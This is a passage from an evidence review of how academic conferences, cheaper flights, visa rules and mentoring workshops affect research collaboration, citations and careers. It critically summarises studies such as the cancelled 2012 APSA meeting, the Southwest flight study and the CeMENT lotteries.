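Among the attendees, three characteristics predicted more papers with other attendees after the conference:

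- Junior scientists, meaning those who had first published at most ten years earlier, wrote 64 percent more than senior ones.
- A one-standard-deviation increase in earlier collaborations with attendees went with 117 percent more.
- A one-standard-deviation increase in distance from the venue went with 9 percent fewer.

These comparisons leave out non-attendees, so they can't show who gained most from attending. People who have written together often do so again, with or without a conference. People near the venue were also near one another, so the distance result has the same problem as the distance instrument.

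In the unadjusted data, junior scientists wrote slightly fewer papers with other attendees than senior scientists did. Their 64 percent advantage appears only when the regression compares people with the same number of publications and the same earlier ties. Junior attendees published less, but they wrote a larger share of their papers with people from the conference. Chai and Freeman think this is because a conference lets unknown researchers show what they can do. That makes sense, but junior researchers also write much of their work with supervisors, who may have been at the same conference.

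### Cheaper flights

If meeting in person helps, making it cheaper should lead to more joint papers. Catalini and colleagues tested this with 758 pairs of American chemists who worked at least 200 miles apart and wrote together at least once during the study. Southwest began flying between each pair's cities between 1994 and 2011. Its arrival on a route cut the average fare by about 17 percent and raised the number of passengers by 56 percent.

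After Southwest arrived, the pairs wrote about 66 percent more joint papers (95 percent interval, 31 to 110). Each pair had been writing only about one joint paper every ten years, and the researchers roughly calculate that the flights added 0.05 papers per pair per year, or about 375 papers in total. Joint papers had not been rising before the flights began, which counts against the idea that Southwest chose cities whose universities were already growing.

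The increase appeared in the same year the flights started. Chemistry journals typically took three to ten months to publish a paper, so many of the first extra papers probably came from projects that had already begun. The effect was also stronger for pairs who wrote together both before and after the flights started. Cheaper travel seems to help people keep working together at least as much as it helps them start.

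The gains depended on how productive the chemists were compared with their departments. Joint papers rose by 137 percent when both chemists were above their department's average, by 76 percent when only one was, and by a statistically insignificant 26 percent when neither was. Catalini and colleagues conclude that cheap flights help talented people who lack equally good colleagues nearby. But the best chemist at a top university is also above the department's average, so the result may instead mean that productive people gain more wherever they work. The effect was also larger for younger scientists and for pairs who lived further apart.

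Once the flights began, pairs of above-average chemists wrote about half as many papers with less productive colleagues in their own departments. But across all the chemists in the sample, papers with local colleagues rose by about 10 percent, partly because the less productive chemists wrote more with one another. The new long-distance papers may still have replaced papers with people in other cities.

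The effects of these flights are only a rough guide to the effects of conferences. A new route between two chemists' home cities does little to help them attend a conference in a third city. The study also probably measures mostly repeated contact between people who already knew of each other, while a conference offers a few days with several hundred strangers.

### Long flights and visas

Ploszaj (2025), in *Air travel and research collaboration*, extends the question to the whole world using an airline crew regulation. For decades, many countries required airlines to carry a second crew on flights scheduled to last more than 12 hours, or roughly 6,000 miles. Airlines therefore ran far more direct flights between cities just under 6,000 miles apart than between cities just over 6,000 miles apart. A regression discontinuity design compares cases on either side of such a cut-off, assuming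 they are otherwise alike.

In 2014, scientists near a pair of airports just beyond the cut-off wrote between 2.6 and 8 fewer joint papers than scientists near a pair just inside it. The lower figures are more believable. The estimate fell from 6.5 to 2.6 when Ploszaj controlled for how much research each area produced, which suggests that the cities on the two sides of the cut-off differed. He also ran the analysis for 1989, when few aircraft could fly that far economically and the cut-off shouldn't have mattered. Only the versions without this control showed an effect for that year.

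The study has no data on scientists' trips, and direct flights could also lead to joint papers by bringing students or business investment. In a separate analysis of papers with foreign coauthors, the effect of long-haul connections was about three times as large within 50 miles of an airport as at 50 to 150 miles, and it disappeared beyond 150 miles. Scientists in big, well-connected cities gained the most.

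Visa requirements are another barrier to meeting. In December 2023, China began letting citizens of certain countries enter without a visa for short stays. *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (Cai, Liu and Wang, 2025) compared 15 of these countries with 66 others, using the number of papers their scientists posted to the preprint server arXiv each month with Chinese coauthors. Joint papers rose by about 14 percent (95 percent interval, 4 to 25). The rise was about 28 percent for countries with weaker research systems and a statistically insignificant 9 percent for stronger ones. It was also larger for countries further from China.

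The apparent gain for outsiders is uncertain because the percentages for weaker countries are based on very few papers. In half of the monthly observations, a country had at most one joint paper with China. The increase was also already visible in the first month, too soon for strangers to have met in Beijing and posted a paper. Existing partners may have used the visits to finish their work, or the better diplomatic relations that led China to waive visas may have encouraged collaboration in other ways.

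Cai and colleagues also found that the policy had a smaller effect where scientists were already writing more conference papers with Chinese colleagues. They take this to mean conferences and visits are partly substitutes. If so, a conference would be most useful to people who have few other chances to meet. But the result is only significant at the 10 percent level, and writing a conference paper together doesn't mean both authors attended.

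Visa requirements also limit who can attend conferences. According to Nature's *Citizenship privilege harms science* (2024), people from 132 of 134 countries in the global south need a visa to visit the United States, compared with 20 of 61 in the global north. In April 2024, the next available appointment at the American consulate in Bogotá was in March 2026, so a Colombian scientist who applied then would have missed nearly two years of US conferences.

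The problem has since spread to people who used to travel easily. Physics Today's *Conference organizers, potential participants fault US policies for falling attendance* (2025) attributes falling attendance and cancelled talks at many American meetings to uncertainty about visas and funding. In May 2026, Times Higher Education's *European academics shun US business conference over Trump fears* (2026) reported that many European scholars were skipping the Academy of Management's annual meeting in Philadelphia, which typically draws up to 14,000 people. Some were worried about data privacy, and others objected to American travel bans. These reports show who is missing, but they don't measure how many collaborations were lost as a result.

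Travel grants might help people whose main obstacle is money. The Gordon conferences offer grants to accepted applicants who can't pay. In the Southwest study, the estimated effect was almost twice as large for chemists in poorly funded departments as for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A grant to someone who would have come anyway only saves their employer money, and a grant can't help a scientist who is waiting two years for a visa appointment.

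### Women at a technology conference

The best evidence on gender comes from a field experiment at an information technology conference. Bapna and Funk, in *Interventions for Improving Professional Networking for Women*, found that women met 42 percent fewer new contacts than men, spent 48 percent less time talking to them and added 25 percent fewer connections on LinkedIn. The researchers suspected that women might find it harder to work out whom to meet, or harder to start talking to strangers.

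They designed an email for each problem and randomly assigned who received which. The University of Minnesota's *Improving professional networking outcomes for women* explains how the emails worked. The first email recommended people to meet, but if Ana's list included Ben, Ben's list didn't necessarily include Ana. Ben's list pointed to other people, so Ana could reach many more participants through him. The second introduced members of a small group to one another, so everybody on Ana's list also had Ana on theirs.

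The one-way recommendations worked better than the mutual introductions. Women who received them met 57 percent more new contacts, talked to them for 90 percent longer and added 29 percent more LinkedIn connections. If the original gaps describe people who received neither email, this would have brought women to about 91 percent of men's level for new contacts and close to parity for talking time and LinkedIn connections. Their odds of changing jobs also rose by a factor of 1.6. The mutual introductions increased women's talking time by 66 percent. Neither email improved men's results.

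This is an encouraging result for a very cheap intervention, but Bapna and Funk measured contacts and job changes, not joint projects. The Harvard symposium showed that it may take more than a hundred extra conversations to produce one extra grant application. And their participants were IT professionals, who may go to conferences for different reasons than scientists.

Evidence from science is much thinner. The Harvard symposium gave no clear answer. In the Southwest study, pairs that included a woman didn't respond to cheaper flights. Catalini and colleagues suggest that women may have less freedom to travel. But only one in ten of their chemists was a woman, so perhaps 140 of the 758 pairs included one. With so few, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

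In *Networking frictions in venture capital, and the gender gap in entrepreneurship*, Howell and Nanda studied a Harvard Business School competition in which the number of venture capital investors on each participant's panel was decided by chance. Men who presented to more investors were substantially more likely to start a venture-backed company after graduating, but women saw no benefit. This appears to be partly because women were less likely to contact the investors afterwards.

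### Outsiders or insiders

Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers measure the gain as a percentage or as a number of papers. In the Gordon study, the regressions without instruments suggest that newcomers who attended wrote over ten times as many papers with attendees as newcomers who didn't. For people with earlier ties, the increase was only about 38 percent, but they were already writing almost one such paper a year, so that is about 0.3 more papers a year. Newcomers started from almost nothing, so their much larger percentage increase comes to perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 papers a year. Selection probably inflates the estimates for both groups.

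An organiser who wants as many joint papers as possible might therefore favour people who already know one another. But most of the extra papers would come from partnerships that can survive without a conference, since old coauthors can contact each other anyway. Newcomers have fewer alternatives, so although they produce fewer joint papers, more of those papers may depend on the conference. None of these studies tests this directly.

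Researchers can also be outsiders in different ways. The chemists who gained most from cheap flights were productive, and some probably lived in places with few good partners. They were outsiders because of their location, but others had good reason to work with them. Their less productive colleagues were outsiders in a different sense, and they lost some of their best local coauthors. A conference that helps promising researchers from small institutions could likewise cost the colleagues they leave behind some of their best coauthors.

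Newcomers probably also gain more from a meeting when organisers arrange some of the introductions. At the investors' panels, participants had to follow up on their own, and only men benefited. At the IT conference, people were told whom to look for, and women benefited most. At the Scialog workshops, the funder put strangers in small groups, and these groups seemed to matter most at meetings where few people knew one another. The three settings are very different, and only the IT experiment varied how much help people received, but the pattern suggests that a programme of talks and coffee breaks favours people who already know whom to approach.

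## Presenting work and being noticed

A conference can also help someone's career without leading to a collaboration. A person who hears a talk may later cite the paper, or remember the speaker when a colleague is hiring, even if the two never speak. Counts of coauthorships and co-applications don't capture these benefits, so some researchers have measured whether presenting a paper brings it more citations.

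### Papers that nobody presented

The 2012 cancellation reduced coauthorship among the participants and also left about 3,000 political science papers without an audience. To find out what happened to these papers, de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, listed 29,142 papers from the APSA and MPSA meetings of 2009 to 2012 and searched for them online. The citation results use 15,144 of these, because they looked up every APSA paper but only about a fifth of the MPSA ones.

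Four years after the storm, 14.5 percent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had at least one citation. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that the cancellation lowered this share by 5.7 percentage points, from about 20 percent. The reduction after two years was 3.3 points, from about 10 percent to 7. Each paper also lost around five downloads on SSRN.

The 95 percent interval for the four-year figure runs from 0.1 to 11.2 points, which is wide for such a big dataset, partly because of when citations were counted. The researchers checked all the papers on nearly the same dates, so those from 2009 had had three more years to attract citations than those from 2012. If APSA papers gain citations faster than MPSA papers, the gap between the two meetings will be narrower for recent papers even without a storm. The researchers therefore allowed for a straight-line trend in the gap and measured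 how far 2012 departed from it, but three earlier meetings are too few to estimate a trend reliably. As with coauthorship, the margin of error does not account for the storm having hit only one meeting.

The estimate also depends on which papers the researchers compare. It rises to 9.1 points when they compare papers by the same author. When they compare only papers whose authors had similar records, it falls to 4.7 points and is no longer statistically significant.

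A bigger problem is that two years after the 2012 meetings, the researchers could find only 27 percent of the papers on Google Scholar, and they counted the rest as having no citations. Some authors had given up on the project or never posted the paper. Others had probably changed the title too much for the search to recognise it. If presenting a paper leads its author to rewrite and rename it, the search will miss more of the presented papers, and the study will understate the conference's benefit.

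The cancellation also made papers 5.8 percentage points less likely to appear on Google Scholar. About 40 percent of the papers that did appear had a citation by then. At that rate, the papers missing because of the storm would account for about 2.3 of the 3.3 points lost after two years. The true share is probably lower, since papers that authors nearly abandon tend to be weaker. Still, a good part of the effect may come from authors not finishing their papers or putting them online without the conference, rather than from losing an audience.

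### Improving a paper or advertising it

De Leon and McQuillin call these two routes maturation, in which presenting a paper helps its author improve or release it, and advertisement, in which more people hear of it. Estimates based on the cancellation probably understate both effects, because authors had already prepared their talks and APSA sent every participant a printed programme afterwards.

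In the comparison of papers by the same author, the chance of a citation from another participant and the chance of one from an outsider both fell by around 45 percent. If advertisement were the main cause, we would expect the lost citations to have come mainly from people who would have been at the conference. Citations from people in the same session may be an exception, since they seem to have almost disappeared, but only about 2 percent of papers ever had one.

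The researchers then split the papers by how established their authors were. The table gives the estimated effect of the cancellation after four years, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Authors | At least one citation | A citation from the same session |
|---|---|---|
| At a top-10 institution | +12.4 (9.5) | +0.3 (0.3) |
| At an institution outside the top 100 | −8.9 (3.9) | −0.8 (0.9) |
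| No earlier citations | −7.1 (3.2) | +0.2 (0.2) |
| Some earlier citations | −4.3 (6.0) | −4.0 (1.9) |
| No recent paper in a top journal | −6.5 (3.1) | +0.2 (0.7) |
| A recent paper in a top journal | −6.7 (7.2) | −5.3 (2.5) |

De Leon and McQuillin conclude that less established authors gain most, mainly through maturation. Their table only partly supports this. Authors without a paper in a top journal lost almost exactly as much as authors with one. The estimate is significant only for the less established group, because they wrote three times as many papers.

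The results by institution are more suggestive. Authors from institutions outside the top 100 lost citations, while those from the top ten may have gained some. The researchers mention that citations may have shifted from the first group to the second. This would be displacement again, because readers who never heard the newcomer's paper would have cited one from a famous department instead.

They also conclude that established authors gain through advertisement, because people in the same session later cite them. The last column and a split by number of publications both fit this. But of the 70 estimates in the full breakdown, nine are significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce three or four.

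Conferences are also only one source of feedback. In Minondo's sample of papers by new economics PhDs, a one-standard-deviation increase in departmental seminars was associated with a 31 percent higher journal impact factor, and a one-standard-deviation increase in individual comments was associated with a 16 percent higher one.

### Two talks at the same time

Teplitskiy and colleagues study computer science conferences that publish the papers they accept. These papers are finished, so feedback can no longer improve them, and everyone can read them online. Any effect of a talk therefore has to come through attention. Of these studies, theirs is also the closest to AI research, although most of its data come from two conferences on how people use computers.

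The researchers used Confer, an app that let attendees browse the programme, "like" papers and receive a personal timetable. Their data contain 83,726 likes by 2,481 users at conferences held between 2013 and 2020.

Suppose Ana and Ben have both liked the same paper. Ana has liked no other talk in that 15-minute slot, so she is free to hear it. Ben has liked two other talks in the slot, so on average he has a one-in-three chance of hearing it. Both are interested in the paper and can read it online. If people in Ana's position later cite such papers more often than people in Ben's, hearing the talk is probably the reason.

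But Ana may cite more papers than Ben in general, and organisers may give stronger papers quieter slots. The regression therefore includes a constant for each user and another for each paper:

*Y*ᵢⱼ = τ × 1/(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1) + *P*ᵢ + *U*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ

*Y*ᵢⱼ equals 1 if user *j* cites paper *i* within two years, and 0 otherwise. *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of other talks the user liked in the same slot. *P*ᵢ and *U*ⱼ are constants for each paper and each user, and εᵢⱼ is everything left over. τ is the effect of being free to attend, compared with having no chance of attending.

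The researchers estimate that being free to hear a talk, rather than having no chance of hearing it, raised the share of liked papers that users cited from 2.4 percent to 3.9 percent. That is a gain of 1.5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62.5 percent. After five years, the gain was 2.4 points on a baseline of 3.7 percent.

"No chance" is an extrapolation, because hardly any users in the data came close to it. Users had four or more clashes in fewer than 1 percent of cases. An ordinary clash between two talks means a loss of half of τ, or 0.75 points.

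The app recorded which talks people liked but not which ones they attended, so the 1.5-point increase is an intention-to-treat effect. If only half of the users with a free slot went to the talk, hearing it would add about 3 points.

### What would break the comparison

The design fails if clashes depend on how much a particular user cares about a particular paper. The constants can't remove this problem, because that interest is specific to the pair of user and paper. Ana might badly want to hear one talk and delete everything else in that slot from her timetable. The paper would then appear in the data without a clash, and she would have cited it anyway. Or Ben might select three talks in the same slot because he isn't especially keen on any of them.

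When Teplitskiy and colleagues controlled for how close each paper was to the user's own work and whether the user shared an institution with the authors, the estimate stayed at 1.5 points. It rose to 4.3 points when they dropped every paper without a clash, which removes any slots that users had cleared.

This counts against the idea that deleted clashes created the effect, but it also fits poorly with the model, which implies that the estimate should stay roughly the same. The researchers suggest that younger scholars like more papers and respond more strongly to talks. Alternatively, people who like many talks at once may care less about each one. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

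The comparison can't rule out displacement either. Ben missed one talk because he was at another, and he may have cited that one instead.

### Finding papers by chance

People who come to a session for one paper often sit through the others because walking out is awkward, so they may discover work they had passed over in the programme or never noticed. To measure this, the researchers looked at 108,402 cases in which a paper the user hadn't liked was in the same session as one they had. Users who were free to attend the session cited 0.9 percent of these extra papers, compared with a baseline of 0.4 percent, which is a rise of 0.5 percentage points, or 125 percent.

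Teplitskiy and colleagues calculate that such chance discoveries made up 30.5 percent of the citations that talks produced. The total was modest, at about 935 extra citations of liked papers and 410 of the others, or just over 0.2 per presented paper within two years. Citations by attendees who didn't use the app would add to this.

Both effects came mostly from papers close to the user's own research. The researchers measured closeness by comparing titles and abstracts. Among the closest quarter of papers, being free to attend added 2.7 points for liked papers and 1.9 points for the others. Among the more distant half, the effects were small and not statistically significant.

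People evidently miss a lot of the work nearest to their own, even when it is online, though one might expect them to know it already. Similarly, at the Harvard symposium, sharing a room led to joint grant applications only among people in the same clinical area.

Users may also have skipped talks on distant subjects even when they were free to attend. To try to account for this, the researchers compared extra papers in sessions whose liked papers were equally close to the user's work. Users still cited the distant extra papers less, which suggests that unfamiliar ideas are harder to use even for people who attend the talk. But this check omits user and paper fixed effects, so it is weaker than the main result.

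### Economists and mathematicians

Evidence from two other fields is easier to explain by selection. *Conference Presentations and Academic Publishing* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2019) compared 4,045 papers that economists presented at three major annual conferences with 55,125 papers that the same economists didn't present there. The presented papers were 14.7 percentage points more likely to be published in a journal. This advantage disappeared when the study compared papers by the same author and controlled for features such as the number of coauthors. For the most prestigious journals, an advantage of 1.3 points remained, which is large relative to the 2.8 percent of papers in the sample that appeared in them.

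The gain came entirely from the American Economic Association's meeting, where it was 4.8 points. Authors have good reason to send their best work to the most prestigious conference, and the organisers then choose among the submissions, so selection would produce this pattern even if presenting had no effect. The researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate a causal effect.

The same problem affects their finding that papers presented on the first morning of that meeting did best in top journals and those presented on the last afternoon did worst. Audiences may have been tired by the end, but organisers may also have scheduled the weaker sessions last.

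Their monthly data are more convincing. Online views of a paper's abstract rose by about 6 percent in the month of the conference and 4 percent in the next, compared with the same paper's earlier views. Selection can't easily explain a jump in that month. But the average paper had only about seven views a month, so the jump amounts to less than one extra view per paper. Monthly citations showed no clear rise.

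In the journal version, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021) conclude that prominent authors and men benefit most. According to VoxEU's *Conference presentations and academic publishing*, a summary by the same researchers, men's papers were more likely to reach top journals if they had been presented, while the gain for women's papers was close to zero. This is also only a correlation, and the gap might arise because audiences pay women less attention or because journal editors treat their papers differently. The result for prominent authors conflicts with de Leon and McQuillin's view that newcomers gain most, and neither study is strong enough to settle the matter.

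Head, Li and Minondo (2019), in *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows*, studied who cites whom in mathematics, partly using data from the Joint Mathematics Meetings, a large annual US conference, from 1990 to 2009. Taking part in the same meeting made almost no difference to whether one mathematician cited another's paper. But if the author presented that paper at the meeting, the odds of a citation were 8.3 times as high.

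These odds are for a very rare event. In the researchers' full database, about 9 in every 100,000 possible citations occurred, and 8.3 times that rate is still less than one in a thousand.

The contrast between the two results is evidence against one alternative explanation. If mathematicians who go to the same conferences were simply more inclined to cite one another, merely being at the same meeting should have mattered too. The researchers also compared papers in the same narrow field and year, and adjusted for ties such as having had the same PhD adviser. But attendance wasn't random, and people working on the same problem as a paper that year had an extra reason to come when it was presented. Head and colleagues call their causal assumption strong. In the study of clashing talks, citation rates rose by a factor of only about 1.6 for liked papers and 2.3 for the others, so selection may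 well account for part of the 8.3-fold increase.

Personal ties also seem to spread news of papers. On average, each tie between two mathematicians, such as having once worked in the same department, was associated with 80 percent higher odds of a citation. Ties mattered more for recent and little-cited papers, which people are less likely to find on their own.

### Citations and careers

A citation shows that somebody found a paper and had a reason to mention it, whether to build on it, disagree with it or note it in passing. None of these four studies tracked whether the extra attention led to a job, a promotion or a grant for the authors.

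Citations could easily overstate how much a talk helps a career. No hiring committee would notice 0.2 extra citations, and citations come too late to help someone already applying for jobs. A first citation may help a newcomer more, so the political science result may be more relevant here than its size suggests.

But citations also miss much of what a job seeker would hope for from a talk. Many people who learn about a paper never write anything that would call for citing it. A job seeker may need to impress only one listener, such as a laboratory head who offers an interview or a funder who remembers the speaker's name, and citation databases don't record either outcome.

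Going by the computer science results, most of the people a talk influences work on nearly the same thing as the speaker. They can judge the speaker's work well and may know of suitable vacancies, though some will be applying for the same jobs.

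## Jobs and careers: what has been tested

Researchers have much less causal evidence on jobs than on coauthorship. Databases record who wrote with whom, but not whether a chat after a talk led to an interview. Bapna and Funk found more job changes among women who received recommended contacts at an IT conference. For research careers, the best evidence comes from a cancelled round of interviews and a workshop that admitted people at random. Economists have also run experiments on job fairs, though for very different workers.

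"Getting a job through a conference" can also mean several things. A candidate may hear of a vacancy there, or an employer may assess the candidate there, in a formal interview or over lunch. The employer may later hire the candidate. That hire may add a person to the field, or may fill a post that someone else in the field would have taken. Each of these steps can happen without the next, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

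### The job interviews that the storm cancelled

Political science departments also use the APSA meeting to interview job candidates and decide whom to invite for a campus visit, usually for posts that start a year later. The storm that stopped the 2012 meeting also stopped these interviews. Brintnall (2012) reported in *Annual Meeting and Exhibit Review* that APSA's president and incoming president called the cancellation "a particular problem for the untenured members of our association".

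But the share of candidates who found academic work was about the same as in the years on either side, as Campos and colleagues note. The figures come from the American Political Science Association's *Six Years of Political Science Doctoral Student Placement, 2009-2014* (2015), which summarises what graduate programmes reported about their students. The table gives percentages of candidates, and the interviews were cancelled in 2012–13.

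| Outcome | 2009–10 | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty post | 63.0 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Postdoctoral post | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| Either of these | 78.9 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.6 |
| Non-academic job | 10.3 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| No job | 9.2 | 13.4 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 |

In the storm year, slightly fewer candidates got faculty posts than the year before, and more got postdoctoral ones. The longer series makes it doubtful that missed interviews pushed candidates into temporary work. The faculty share had been falling for years, and it barely recovered when the interviews returned. The postdoctoral share was close to normal in the storm year. The year before, 2011–12, was unusual, and only 37 programmes answered the survey that year, about half the usual number.

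The stable total doesn't show that the interviews were useless either. A department with money for a post will usually fill it, and if it can't interview people in New Orleans, it can presumably phone them or rely on their papers and references. The number of people hired then stays the same, even if different people get the jobs. For example, a candidate from a little-known university who would have interviewed well might lose out to one with a famous supervisor. The survey also doesn't record which candidates had planned to interview at APSA, or whether departments were happy with the people they hired.

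Campos and colleagues acknowledge that individuals or the quality of matches may have suffered, and looked for indirect signs of this. Because people who leave academia mostly stop publishing, the researchers checked whether participants with no earlier publications became less likely to publish after the cancellation. They describe the effects as "weak, and ambiguous in direction". This test could easily miss real harm, since many early-career researchers who stay in academia publish nothing in a given two-year period. The cancelled interviews therefore provide very little evidence about individual careers.

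### A workshop that admitted economists at random

The CeMENT workshops provide much better evidence. A committee of the American Economic Association (AEA) set them up to help junior women economists at research universities get tenure. Each two-day workshop resembled a small conference and took place alongside the AEA's annual meeting. Participants joined groups of four or five people from the same field, with one or two senior women as mentors. They circulated papers in advance, and each group spent about an hour discussing each member's work. Panels of mentors also gave advice on publishing, grants, teaching and the tenure process.

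More women applied than the workshops could take, so the organisers drew lots within each research area. This avoids selection bias, because the women who missed out had also applied.

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) followed the first three groups of applicants. Five years after the 2004 workshop, participants had about three more publications than the women who had not been picked in the random draw, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. But that comparison included only 79 women, and the 95 percent confidence interval for publications runs from almost no gain to nearly six more publications.

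In the 2006 random draw, every applicant from a top-ten department happened to win a place, so the participants started with an advantage. For the 2004 and 2006 groups combined, the estimated gain in top-journal publication after three years was 20 percentage points. It fell to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for earlier top publications and jobs at top departments.

Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, checked where 365 applicants to six workshops had ended up by 2018. Because 28 of the 163 women who lost their first lottery later reapplied and attended, the researchers used the original lottery result as an instrumental variable for attendance. The intervals below come from their standard errors.

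| Position in 2018 | Average rate (%) | Effect of attending (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0 | +11.0 | 0 to +22 |
| Tenure at any institution | 55.1 | −5.3 | −17 to +6 |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | 12.6 | +9.3 | +1 to +17 |
| Tenure outside the top 200 | 18.6 | −12.0 | −22 to −2 |
| Last job outside academia | 23.3 | −9.5 | −20 to +1 |

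The workshops seem to have kept some women in academia and helped some get tenure at better institutions, but they didn't detectably raise the overall chance of getting tenure. The first two rows are compatible because people on the tenure track may still be waiting for a decision.

These are large effects for two days, and most of the intervals only just exclude zero. The tenure result also depends on the ranking cutoff. The gain is significant at the 5 percent level for the top 50 and at the 10 percent level for the top 30, but not for the top 100 or the top 200. The direction of the effects is believable, since the women were also more productive, but the exact sizes are not reliable.

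### Mentoring or meeting people

Participants got advice, comments on a paper, role models and new contacts together, so comparing them with the other applicants can't show which of these helped. Ginther and Na (2021), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, tried to find out by looking at the coauthors of 512 women who had applied to eight workshops.

Attending the workshop gave a woman about three more coauthors before tenure, an increase of 51 percent, and 1.6 more papers. Collaborations formed at the workshop explain little of the increase in coauthors. They produced only 20 of the 3,161 papers that the applicants published before tenure, and when Ginther and Na left those papers out, participants still had about three more coauthors than the control group.

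Ginther and Na had expected the new coauthors to come from the workshop. They conclude that the information and advice helped participants build their networks elsewhere. This is probably part of the explanation, but contacts can also help without becoming coauthors. A mentor might introduce someone to a future collaborator or invite her to give a seminar, and Blau and colleagues heard from many participants who had stayed in touch. To separate the effect of advice from the effect of contacts, the organisers would have had to give some applicants the advice without the small groups, and others the groups without the mentors.

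The conference studies mostly count papers that participants write with one another, a measure that would have missed nearly all of CeMENT's benefit. But CeMENT is weak evidence for conferences of talks and coffee breaks, because few of them have a senior researcher read each newcomer's paper and discuss it for an hour.

### Job fairs in the Philippines and Ethiopia

Job fairs, like some conferences, bring employers and candidates together for a day or two. In *Do job fairs matter?*, Beam (2016) studied a fair in Bulan, a rural municipality in the Philippines, attended by one domestic company and five agencies recruiting for jobs abroad. She invited all the young adults in her sample, and offered those in randomly chosen neighbourhoods a fast-food voucher worth about $3.40 if they came. The voucher raised attendance by 39 percentage points, from 13 percent.

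At most two of the 210 study participants who attended the fair later worked for an employer there, so it failed as a way of matching people with those employers. But ten months after the fair, attending had raised the chance of having a formal job by an estimated 10.6 percentage points (95 percent interval, 1 to 21). Attending didn't detectably change whether people worked at all, and the move into formal jobs was mostly out of self-employment.

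The fair seems to have changed where people looked for work. Attendees were 7 percentage points more likely to search outside the province in the next two months, mostly through friends and family. Beam writes in a World Bank blog post about the study that this effect came entirely from people who had never applied or interviewed for a job.

*Matching Frictions and Distorted Beliefs* (Abebe, Caria and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment in Addis Ababa. The researchers randomly chose 1,007 young jobseekers and 248 firms to invite to two job fairs, and 606 jobseekers and 170 firms came. They gave each jobseeker a list of 15 firms to meet. An algorithm selected ten of the firms using both sides' preferences, and the other five were picked at random.

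The researchers recorded 2,191 contacts between jobseekers and firms, which led to 105 interviews and 76 job offers. Jobseekers rejected most of the offers, and only 14 people were hired, or about one per 156 contacts, according to J-PAL's *Job Fairs for Employment Matching in Ethiopia*. The algorithm's rankings predicted who met whom, so the matchmaking seems to have worked for bringing about meetings.

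Abebe and colleagues think the main obstacle was unrealistic expectations. Inexperienced jobseekers with only a high school education typically wanted at least 1,300 birr a month, while firms typically paid such people 855. The firms hoped to recruit graduates for professional jobs but were apparently disappointed, since most of their offers went to people without a degree.

Six months after the second fair, invited jobseekers were willing to accept wages about 7 percent lower than the control group would, and they had visited the city's job boards more often. Invited firms advertised more. Among jobseekers without higher education, the share with a permanent job doubled, from about 6 to 12 percent. The fairs produced far too few hires to explain this increase, so most of it must have come from searching afterwards.

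These results are only a rough guide to research jobs. In Ethiopia, the employment gains went mostly to people who had only finished high school, while better-educated jobseekers started with more realistic expectations. Scientists with a doctorate usually know roughly what employers in their own field want and pay. People moving in from another field may not, and might gain more from a few frank conversations with employers.

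Research groups also recruit differently. The invited Ethiopian firms hired an average of 52 workers in the year of the fairs, so most had vacancies when they attended. A research group that hires once a year may have no vacancy at the time of a conference. It can also read a candidate's papers and call her supervisor, which could make a conversation less necessary, or more useful as a final check.

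Job offers also don't always lead to employment, especially when the job requires moving. In *Unilateral Facilitation Does Not Raise International Labor Migration from the Philippines*, Beam, McKenzie and Yang helped people look for work abroad. The most intensive help doubled the rate of job offers but had no detectable effect on how many people left. A conference that counts the offers its attendees receive could therefore overstate its effect on employment.

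### Interviewing without the conference

Economists used to hold first-round academic interviews at the American Economic Association's annual meeting. These interviews moved online because of the pandemic and have stayed there. According to the association's *ASSA 2026 Job Market Information*, they were to be online again in 2026.

According to the American Economic Association's *AEA Guidance on Timeline for 2022-23 Economics Job Cycle*, interviewing in person put most candidates and employers in one place but kept both groups away from the research sessions. Informal feedback suggested that video's convenience and lower cost outweighed its limits. The American Marketing Association (2022) also recommended video for first interviews after most respondents to a survey preferred it, but it still set aside two months for campus visits.

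Two academic professions have therefore decided that employers don't need a conference for the first round of assessment. But preferences and informal feedback don't show whether candidates now get better or worse jobs. Employers also have to choose a candidate before a video interview, so it can't replace a chance conversation with someone whose application they would have ignored.

American hospitals, which switched to online interviews for trainee doctors in 2020, have produced more data. The results are mixed:

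- *No Geographic Distribution Change Among Residency Applicants in the Neurology Match* found that neurology trainees did not end up in different places.
- Motzkus, Frey and Humbert (2025), in *Virtual Interviews Correlate with Home and In-State Match Rates*, did find a link between online interviews and where students trained, among applicants to one emergency medicine programme.
- *Impact of Away Rotations on Emergency Medicine Match Rates* found no significant change at 11 programmes in the share of new trainees who had already worked there in person as students.

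All three studies compare years before and after the pandemic began. At that time, hospitals also restricted the placements that students use to try out a programme, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the interviews.

Online interviews also made it cheaper to apply widely. *Relationship Between Residency Match Distance From Medical School and Virtual Application* reports that applicants responded by applying to and interviewing with more programmes. In *Interview Hoarding*, Manjunath and Morrill (2021) show mathematically that if doctors accept more interviews but hospitals don't offer more, no doctor who would have found a post before is better off, and many may be worse off.

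For example, two hospitals each have one post and time for one interview, and both prefer Ana to Ben. When interviews require a flight, Ana accepts only the invitation from her favourite hospital. The other hospital interviews Ben, so Ana and Ben both get jobs. When interviews are online, Ana accepts both invitations. She still takes the job at her favourite hospital, but the other hospital has interviewed nobody else, so Ben has no job. Hospitals can avoid this by interviewing more people, and some specialties now let applicants tell a limited number of programmes that they are especially interested.

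### Filling a post and adding a person

A candidate who gets a job through a conference may displace a runner-up. The runner-up may find another post in the field, but if the number of posts is fixed, someone else then misses out and the field does not grow.

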